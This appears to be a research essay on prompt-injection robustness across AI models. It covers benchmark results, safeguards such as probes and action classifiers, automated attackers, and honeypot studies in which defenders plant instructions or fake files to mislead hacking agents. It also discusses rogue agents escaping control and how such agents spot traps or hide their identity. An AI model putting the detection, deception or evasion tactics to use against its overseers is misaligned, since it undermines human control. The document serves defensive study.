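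Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, and Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls it more resistant. But the card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow certain malicious instructions. When Anthropic tested coding and computer-use agents without safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, though it also helped most often with legitimate security work. A model can evidently get better at ignoring injected instructions while becoming more willing to help a user who asks for something harmful. Anthropic has since released a more powerful model, Mythos 5.2 (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

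### Comparing models of one generation

Models that a company releases within a few weeks of each other probably share more of their safety training than successive generations do, so comparing them gives a somewhat better idea of how capability affects robustness.

Sonnet 5's results count against the idea that capability determines robustness. It had the lowest attack success rate of the four models in coding and in the browser, although Anthropic describes its Opus and Mythos classes as more capable. In the browser, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 32 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 also did far better on both tests than Opus 4.8, which came out shortly before it, and an increase in capability can't explain that improvement.

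On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, Sonnet 5 did worst of the four. OpenAI's models also follow the expected order there. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model from October, had similarly split results. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 was about as resistant to adaptive attackers as Anthropic's leading models in coding and computer-use tests, but less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Haiku 5.5 is much less capable than Opus 5.5. In a test of multi-stage hacking, a pre-release version completed 3.3% of the challenges, while Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%.

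One possible explanation is that intensive safety training lets even a weak model resist the kinds of attack it saw in training, while resisting Gray Swan's more varied scenarios depends on general judgement. That would fit the experiments on adversarial training, where protection often failed to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. But Anthropic doesn't publish enough about its training to check this, and there are few models to compare. In an older browser test, Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than the larger Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.5 did better than both.

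For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also tested most of the models with reasoning on and off, which allows a cleaner comparison. For Opus 4.8, reasoning reduced the success rate of attacks in coding from 17.4% to 7.0% per attempt, but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. For Sonnet 5, reasoning reduced the rate in computer use from 6.0% to 2.3%. For Opus 5, it changed the rate by less than one percentage point on all three tests. So the direction of the effect can change with the task even within one model, as it did between models in Jia and colleagues' tests. Users can't turn off reasoning in Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this comparison on that model.

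### OpenAI's own tests and Gray Swan's

OpenAI published less about prompt injection in its system card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. According to VentureBeat, it tested only attacks it already knew about, and only on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* notes that the model resisted jailbreaks slightly less well on OpenAI's own test than GPT-5.4 Thinking, its less capable predecessor.

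For GPT-5.6, OpenAI relied on a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red. It resembles the attacking model OpenAI had trained against its browser agent, but it learns alongside a group of defending models. The defenders earn a reward when they resist an attack and still finish their task.

Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent about as much compute on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs. In a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, GPT-Red revised its attacks as it went and succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. People had succeeded in only a small share of those scenarios.

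OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. On OpenAI's hardest test of what it calls direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as an earlier model, which The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. One kind of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss in capability and no rise in refusals of harmless requests.

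On Gray Swan's benchmark, though, Anthropic's tests found almost no change between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. With only 28 scenarios, that difference is too small to show that either model is more robust.

The two results differ partly because they concern different attacks. OpenAI's sixfold improvement was on direct injections, whereas Gray Swan's benchmark contains only indirect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections but on 3.1% of single attempts in Gray Swan's benchmark, or about 60 times as often. Again, adversarial training against one kind of attack seems to have done little to protect the model against another.

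Differences in how companies count also make their results look further apart than they are. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several tests of indirect injection. If those scores count single attempts, the model failed less than 3% of the time, close to Gray Swan's 3.1%. One company can report a score of 97% and another a failure rate of 20% for the same model, mainly because the second gives the attacker 15 tries.

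The gap between companies also depends on how many attempts are counted. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 15 times as often as attacks on Opus 5 at one attempt (3.1% and 0.2%), and 10 times as often at 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, a 3.1% success rate per attempt would give about a 38% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The measured rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, so its failures were probably concentrated in a few scenarios.

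In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol to both jailbreaks and injections, and credits new methods of safety training for the improvement against jailbreaks. The overview gives no attack success rates, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. OpenAI also retested Astra on jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, which shows that those jailbreaks no longer work but not how easily someone could find a new one.

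OpenAI flags some users as possible risks and trained Astra to refuse them more readily. This complicates any outside test, because a tester with a flagged account could find the model harder to jailbreak than an unflagged attacker would.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol, a later model, was 99.99% robust to direct injections and 97.13% robust to indirect ones, according to the news report *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If these scores also count single attempts, about one indirect injection in 35 still worked. The indirect score is close to the scores above 97% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the tests may differ.

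### The model alone and the model with safeguards

All the Anthropic figures in the table of four models are for the model alone. Anthropic's products also have system-level safeguards, which have often mattered more than the choice of model in the browser.

When Anthropic launched a new version of its Chrome extension, it compared four models under three conditions. An automated attacker combined and adapted known injection techniques, with 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reported the share of individual attempts that succeeded, out of about 2,200 to 3,200 per condition.

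| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Attacks on a user's browser succeeded 10.7% of the time with Sonnet 4 and the old safeguards, and 1.4% of the time with Opus 4.5 and the improved ones. Changing only the model lowered the rate to 7.6%, while changing only the safeguards lowered it to 2.0%. An outsider who saw only the first two figures might easily credit the more capable model for the drop.

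In its later products, Anthropic combined two safeguards into what it calls auto mode. Probes check web pages and other incoming content for text that looks like an injected instruction, and a separate classifier blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them, so an attack has to get past both. In the browser test, auto mode reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8 and from 29.7% to zero for Mythos 5. With auto mode on, no attack worked on Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, so these models looked equally safe even though their attack success rates without it differed by up to thirtyfold.

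The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* refers to this result, which came from 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each. The headline overstates it, because without auto mode attackers succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios, even when Opus 5 used reasoning. Finding no failures in 129 scenarios also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If 2% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a test of this size would still find none about 7% of the time.

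More seriously, the attacks may not have tested auto mode adequately. Anthropic used a curated set of attacks by professional testers and does not report that anyone revised them to get around the safeguards. Several published defences looked nearly perfect until Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to them.

Safeguards helped less for agents that operate a computer through its screen, for which Anthropic used the probes without the action classifier. The probes reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.1% to 5.1% per attempt, but attackers succeeded at least once in 8 of 14 scenarios with the probes and in 7 without them. Against Opus 5, attackers succeeded in one scenario with or without the probes.

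Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks more requests about biology and hacking, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos 5.1. If a jailbreak on those subjects works on Mythos 5.1 but fails on Fable 5.1, capability can't be the reason. Anthropic expects the safeguard classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests.

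Safeguards can change which model answers a request. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic sends most cybersecurity requests for Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, so someone who tries to jailbreak Opus 5.5 for help with hacking may be testing the older model.

### How far the attacks were adapted

Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 card that a model may do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. But the company's tests vary in how well they deal with this problem.

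Gray Swan's benchmark uses a fixed list of attacks from early 2026. The attackers targeted Gemini 3.1 Pro in the competition that produced the list, but they didn't search for weaknesses particular to models released later. Anthropic therefore says that Gemini's result isn't comparable with the others. The list contains only attacks that worked on many models, which makes the comparison fairer but may leave out attacks that work on only one model.

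The coding test comes closer to an adaptive attack because Anthropic uses Shade, a tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. However, Shade's attacker was tuned on an earlier set of models before Anthropic used it to test the new ones. It was well adapted to the 40 scenarios but not to Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 was one of the earlier models, some of the fall from 7.03% to 0.56% reflects an outdated attack rather than a model that is harder to attack in general. Similarly, the Go program KataGo did well against attackers it had trained on but then lost to new ones.

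Anthropic has sometimes run bug bounties that pay people for successfully attacking its newest model directly. It had not finished setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the system card, so the card lacks the kind of evidence that would best resolve this doubt.

OpenAI's results show that models can score well on fixed robustness tests and still be vulnerable to other attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models score too well on common robustness tests for the tests to distinguish between them. Yet GPT-Red, the attacker described in the paper, broke nearly every model it attacked, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI had been training its models on GPT-Red's attacks since GPT-5.3, so GPT-5.5 had already been trained against an earlier version of the attacker.

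### Who chooses the tests

Developers decide which tests to run, which models to compare and when to retire a test, and they run many of the tests themselves. For example, Anthropic ran the comparison of its models with OpenAI's and published the ranking, in which its own model came first, although outside organisations, including Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI, helped develop the benchmark. The benchmark builds on a competition by Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

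Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some, so the set-up doesn't seem to have favoured Claude in this respect. Anthropic has also published unflattering results, such as the 29.7% for Mythos 5 and the low refusal rate of Opus 5.5. But nobody outside the companies can check whether a developer trained its models on attacks like those in a test it later reports.

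The choice of test can also unintentionally hide a weakness. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco, which sells security products, criticised developers for relying on single-message attacks. In Cisco's tests, these attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 2.7% against GPT-5.4. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the rates rose to 16.2% and 24.7%, reversing the models' order.

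## Would more capable rogue agents be harder to manipulate through text?

The people trying to stop a rogue agent would be the ones writing the hostile text, which reverses the usual roles. The closest experiments so far involve AI hackers, agents that break into computers on a person's orders. Like a rogue agent, an AI hacker works against the defender and outside the defender's control, but it has to read whatever the defender's computer sends back.

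Models from 2024 nearly always obeyed instructions planted in the text they read. In tests so far, models from 2026 have mostly ignored such instructions, but convincing false information has still misled them.

### Planted instructions in 2024 and 2025

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, tested a defence called Mantis, which adds fake services to a computer, such as a file server that lets anyone log in. These look easy to break into, so an AI hacker tends to try them first. Once the agent gets in, Mantis replies with instructions that the agent reads but a person looking at the screen would not see. Some instructions told the agent to run a program that gave the defender control of the attacker's computer, and others sent it into an endless tree of fake folders.

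The researchers ran three hacking agents, built on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three practice machines with easy flaws. The defender won a run if the planted text made the agent do what the defender intended and the agent failed to break into the real system. The defender won about 95% of runs, and the agents broke into the real system in less than 3%. Without Mantis, the agents had succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the machine and the agent.

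Stronger models did not resist manipulation better. The researchers ran one of the hacking programs with two more models. In matching tests, the defender won 87 of 90 runs against GPT-4, 85 against GPT-4o and 78 against Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. The defender probably won less often against Haiku because Haiku was a less skilled hacker. Its runs against a fake website took 12 to 15 rounds on average, compared with five or six for GPT-4, and an agent receives the hidden text only after breaking into the fake service. Pasquini and colleagues give agents' failure to break in as the main reason Mantis sometimes failed.

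Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, tried a wider range of tricks, most without injected instructions. They planted false logs to make an agent give up, tempting leads to waste its time, and passwords that reveal a model because it copies them differently from a person. They report that these defences protected 11 practice machines with a 100% success rate.

The researchers also list the weaknesses that the tricks exploit, such as agents trusting whatever they read, forgetting earlier findings and following each lead until it ran out. They saw this last habit in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all models from 2024. Some of the weaknesses came from the harness rather than the model. One popular hacking program kept only the last five commands in its chat history, so a better harness would have removed part of the problem without changing the model.

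Planted text has also helped find AI hackers on the open internet. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) set up honeypots (decoy computers meant to attract attackers) and added text that only a language model would respond to. In about three months, the honeypots recorded 8.1 million hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents. These counts can't show how often the planted text worked, because an agent that read it and ignored it could look like any other attacker.

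### The same kinds of text on models from 2026

Two later studies tried similar texts on much newer models, and the texts largely failed.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, adapted 13 texts from Mantis and from the techniques of Ayzenshteyn and colleagues. They planted all 13 in each of 15 web applications with known critical flaws, then let agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3 attack. Each agent had three tries at each application, and an application counted as broken into if any try succeeded. Together, the four agents achieved 29 break-ins out of a possible 60, both with the planted texts and without any defence.

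Eight of the texts had no visible effect, and the other five led the agents to take only one or two extra actions. The agents usually ignored text that had nothing to do with the weakness they were investigating. They checked more relevant leads and soon dropped the false ones. For instance, one agent read that a certain user had a weak password, looked at the list of accounts, found no such user and moved on.

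*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the work on Mantis and the honeypots, planted an instruction telling the agent to report which model it was running on. None of the 30 runs, across five models including Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced the true name. In the 21 runs where nothing else gave the trap away, every agent recognised the text as a prompt injection. In 12 of these, the agent then called the machine a honeypot or a trap because of the text, but kept attacking.

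The contrast with 2024 is large, but it doesn't show that greater capability caused the change, because weaker models from 2026 resisted too. MiniMax M3 was the least successful hacker in the first study, yet the planted texts didn't reduce the number of applications it broke into. In the second, the lighter models GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash never gave their true names. Something the newer models have in common, such as training against injections, may explain the change better. Neither study reran Mantis in its original form. Mantis waits until the agent has broken into a fake service before injecting its text, whereas Wang and colleagues put their texts in place before the attack began. The timing may matter, because Pasquini and colleagues had found that agents were easier to sway once they had made some progress.

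The texts were also old. *Say Shibboleth* took its injection almost word for word from *AgentDojo*, which dates from 2024, so developers have had two years to train their models against it. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks and broke defences that had stopped nearly all such fixed texts. The 2026 results therefore show that well-known injections no longer work on these models, but they don't rule out that other injections would.

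### False information instead of instructions

People can manipulate an agent through text by embedding instructions for it to follow or by giving it false information that misleads its own decisions. The difference matters more for a rogue agent than for a chatbot, because an agent that pursues its own goals has no reason to obey a stranger's instructions but still needs facts about the world, whatever its goals are.

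Most of the evidence on how robustness changes with scale concerns instructions that a model should ignore or requests it should refuse. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in a web page, but not to ignore the facts there, because it usually reads the page to learn them.

Wang and colleagues built AgentSnare to exploit this. It advertises what looks like a maintenance login for the web application, which leads to a fake computer. When the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model generates contents to suit what the agent seems to be looking for. A separate program records every invented fact, so a password or folder stays the same when the agent returns to it.

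The paper compares AgentSnare with two earlier decoys that used the same login. Cowrie is a fake computer with fixed contents, and HoneyLLMd has a language model write its replies but keeps a less complete record. The table shows how many of the 15 applications each agent broke into in at least one of three tries. The last column shows how often an agent's evidence came from AgentSnare's fake computer when the agent claimed to have finished its task.

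| Agent's model | No defence | Planted texts | Cowrie | HoneyLLMd | AgentSnare | Claims based on fake evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 92.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 96.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 81.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 broke into the most applications when nothing obstructed it, yet it relied on fake evidence more often than MiniMax M3, which broke into the fewest. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that agents with more hacking skill are harder to mislead.

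The model that invented the files was also far less capable than the agents it deceived, with only 4 billion parameters. The researchers had trained it on simulated attacks, choosing the invented files that kept the simulated hacker exploring. They also replaced it with GPT-6 Luna, a much stronger general model, in tests against another agent, which broke into six of the 15 applications when they had no defence. With GPT-6 Luna, the agent broke into one application if the program kept its record of facts and four if it didn't. With the small trained model and the record, it broke into none. These numbers are small, but they suggest that training for the task and keeping the facts consistent can make up for a lack of general capability.

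The zeros in the table overstate how well AgentSnare would work against a patient agent. Only 29 of the 60 attacks would have succeeded without AgentSnare, too few to rule out that it fails to stop nearly 10% of such attacks. The agents were also limited to 200 tool calls per attempt, and they spent half of those on the fake computer. They spent some of the rest on the real application, so an agent with more calls might have got through.

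### Whether the agent can check

Wang and colleagues also tested Rouxii, a hacking agent that watches for signs of a honeypot, with GPT-5.4 as its model. Rouxii broke into three applications when there was no defence and none when AgentSnare was in place. Its suspicion made it more careful about what it believed, with 77.6% of its claims based on fake evidence, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.4 agent. But about 40% of its actions still took place in the fake computer.

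Suspicion helps much more against decoys that are always the same. *Say Shibboleth* cites a test in which Rouxii correctly identified widely available honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and 19% of the time when it didn't. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) showed that an AI hacker can use such suspicions to skip likely decoys and spend its effort on real machines. *AgentTrap* (2026) argues that fixed decoys can't keep an agent engaged over many steps. Its honeypot, like AgentSnare, adapts its replies to what the agent does.

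How much capability helps therefore probably depends on what the agent can check. The false claim about a weak password failed because the agent could disprove it with one command. A consistent fake computer is harder to detect from inside, however well the agent reasons. A more capable agent might still think of better checks, such as comparing what it finds with a source that the defender doesn't control. It might also know more to begin with. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with wrongly labelled examples, models that were better at a task were harder to mislead about it.

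*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built partly to study this kind of manipulation. AI agents acting for customers search for businesses, ask them questions and place orders, while other agents answer for the businesses. In one example, a customer wants a restaurant that serves certain Mexican dishes and has free parking.

Suppose the restaurant's agent lies about the parking. The lie contains no instruction that the customer's agent could ignore, and even a very capable agent can't go and look. It can only ask someone else or consider whether the restaurant has a reason to lie. Because such a market has agents on both sides, researchers could use it to tell the same lie to models of different capability, first with no way to check it and then with one. If stronger models did better only in the second case, their advantage would come from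 checking the lie rather than from recognizing it unaided. Even then, the result might not fully apply to a rogue agent, which would have much more reason than a customer's agent to expect an enemy.

### Revealing, stalling and redirecting an agent

Defenders' chances also depend on what they want the agent to do, which might be to reveal itself, waste its time or take a specific action, such as shutting itself down.

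In 2024, redirecting an agent worked about as often as stalling it. With the same fake file server, Mantis got agents to run the defender's program in 148 of 150 runs and trapped them in endless folders in 143 of 150. Redirecting was, if anything, slightly easier, because the agent had to obey only once, while stalling had to keep working until the run ended.

Newer results suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues planted texts to get agents to run a defender's code, but none had a lasting effect, although the agents wasted half of their actions on the fake computer. The fake computer probably worked better because exploring a promising folder fits the agent's goal, while running a stranger's program doesn't. It is also easier to waste an agent's time, since many different actions do that, than to make it take one chosen action.

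Agents identified themselves even more readily when the request looked like part of the job. *Say Shibboleth* describes fake services that hold valuable passwords and require every visitor to fill in a form asking for its model's name. In the comparison with the planted instruction, the form got the true name in 14 of 15 runs and the instruction got it in none of 30. In the nine runs where nothing else revealed the trap, no agent treated the form as hostile during the attack.

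The instruction partly worked. Agents sent 27 messages to the address it gave, though they were empty or contained a false name. A defender who only wanted to know whether an AI was present would have learned that from the messages.

In a larger test, the researchers used three such services on 15 models, with several harnesses and kinds of hacking task. Agents often tried several names, so the researchers took the first plausible one, ignoring the names of outdated models that agents commonly claim to be. This method identified the right model in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the service. The table compares models from the same developer, with the lighter version last.

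| Developer | Stronger model | Correctly named | Lighter model | Correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 Max | 98% | Qwen3.8 27B | 90% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 87% | V4 Flash | 91% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 93% | GLM-5.3 Flash | 96% |

The stronger model revealed its identity more often in one pair and slightly less often in the other two. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that capability makes an agent better at hiding its identity.

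None of these agents had been told to hide it, however. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, they did so in 92% of runs, but they could often still be identified by their writing. Two of the services also required the visitor to write short texts, such as a note explaining a planned change, and a simple program compared the wording with samples from known models. On one of these services, the program picked the right model out of 15 in 81% of runs when the agents had no reason to lie and in 77% when they were lying about their names. A rogue agent could perhaps disguise its style too, but the researchers did not ask the agents to do that.

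### What would change with a rogue agent

The agents in these experiments were following a person's orders. An agent that had escaped its developer's control would differ in several ways, some of which would make it harder to manipulate.

A rogue agent would probably keep the effects of its safety training, because these are part of the model's parameters. Retraining could weaken them, whether the agent did it or someone else did. The agent would lose its developer's system-level safeguards. In some of Anthropic's browser tests, these safeguards did more to stop prompt injections than the choice of model did. A capable agent might replace them, for example by having a second copy of itself screen everything it reads, but that copy would have the same weaknesses.

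Training against injections teaches a model to put the user's instructions first, so its effect on a rogue agent, which has no user, is less clear. The agent might distrust all outside instructions equally, or it might still tend to obey text that seems to come from someone in charge. It would also rely heavily on its own notes and plans over a long task. The most successful strategy in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was to imitate an agent's own reasoning, so planted text that resembles those notes could be especially dangerous to it.

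Panfilov and colleagues' curve suggests that unaided people would find it hard to fool a very capable agent, but defenders could use capable models too. *Say Shibboleth* already does this. Claude Opus 5 designs each fake service, tests it on attacking agents, interviews those agents afterwards about what made them suspicious, and revises the design. If the rogue agent were more capable than any model the defenders had, they would be at a disadvantage in persuading it. AgentSnare used a small model, which suggests that this disadvantage may matter less for building a convincing fake.

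Defenders would also need to practise, because most of the strongest attacks in the literature come from many attempts against a known model. People facing a rogue agent might not know which model it runs on. Mantis avoids this problem by using general-purpose text, but Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a defender could identify the model first and then tailor the text to it. Identification at 90% accuracy would make that practical for models the defenders can obtain. A company whose own model had escaped would have an exact copy and could practise on it privately for as long as it liked, much as researchers trained their attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The copy would be less useful if the agent had changed since it escaped. A model that nobody else had seen would be harder to identify by its writing, and outside defenders would have no copy to practise on.

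Finally, the agent has to read the text. An AI hacker comes to the defender's machine, but a rogue agent might avoid suspicious systems and spend its time renting servers, writing code or corresponding with people. Defenders trying to reach it would have to put text in places that many other agents also read, and instructions that stopped a rogue agent could disrupt ordinary assistants too. Mantis limits this risk by sending its instructions only after a visitor breaks into a fake service, which an innocent agent would rarely do.

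### How many exposures it might take

An agent that works for weeks will read a great deal of text that other people wrote. Every planted text it reads gives defenders another chance. If each one independently works with probability p, the number needed for an even chance of at least one success is

n = log(0.5) / log(1 - p)

If each attempt independently has a 0.2% chance of manipulating the agent, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches 50% after about 350 attempts. At 5% per attempt, it takes about 14. The lower rate matches the single-attempt success rate against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, and the higher one is close to the rate for Opus 4.5 on an older benchmark. By this calculation, even a very robust agent would soon be manipulated if it read thousands of pages that defenders could edit.

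But the exposures would not be independent. As with repeated jailbreaks, a text that fails once will often fail again. Suppose the average success rate is 0.2% because only 2% of the places where defenders can plant text are vulnerable, and text in those places works 10% of the time. Defenders who plant text in 350 unrelated places would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, but if they tried 350 times in one randomly chosen place, their chance would be only about 2%.

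The agent may also notice that it is being manipulated. Suppose each text has a 0.2% chance of working and a 5% chance of alerting the agent, which then ignores everything else the defenders plant. The chance that any text works is at most 0.2 / (0.2 + 5), or about 4%, however many they plant. In *Say Shibboleth*, agents recognised the planted instruction in every run where the researchers looked for suspicion, so 5% may be far too low for crude injections. One agent ended its report by warning that the address was a trap for other AI agents. If copies of a rogue agent shared such warnings, one copy's warning would make all of them harder to fool.

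Dependence between attempts can also help the defenders. Once an agent believes one false thing, it may more readily believe others that fit with it. After agents first entered AgentSnare's fake computer, 57% of their later actions took place there. Copies of the same model might share a weakness, so a text that worked on one could work on the rest before any raised the alarm.

The calculation also treats every success as equally useful. Defenders might need only one revealing message to find out where an agent is running, but they might have to succeed against every copy to shut it down.
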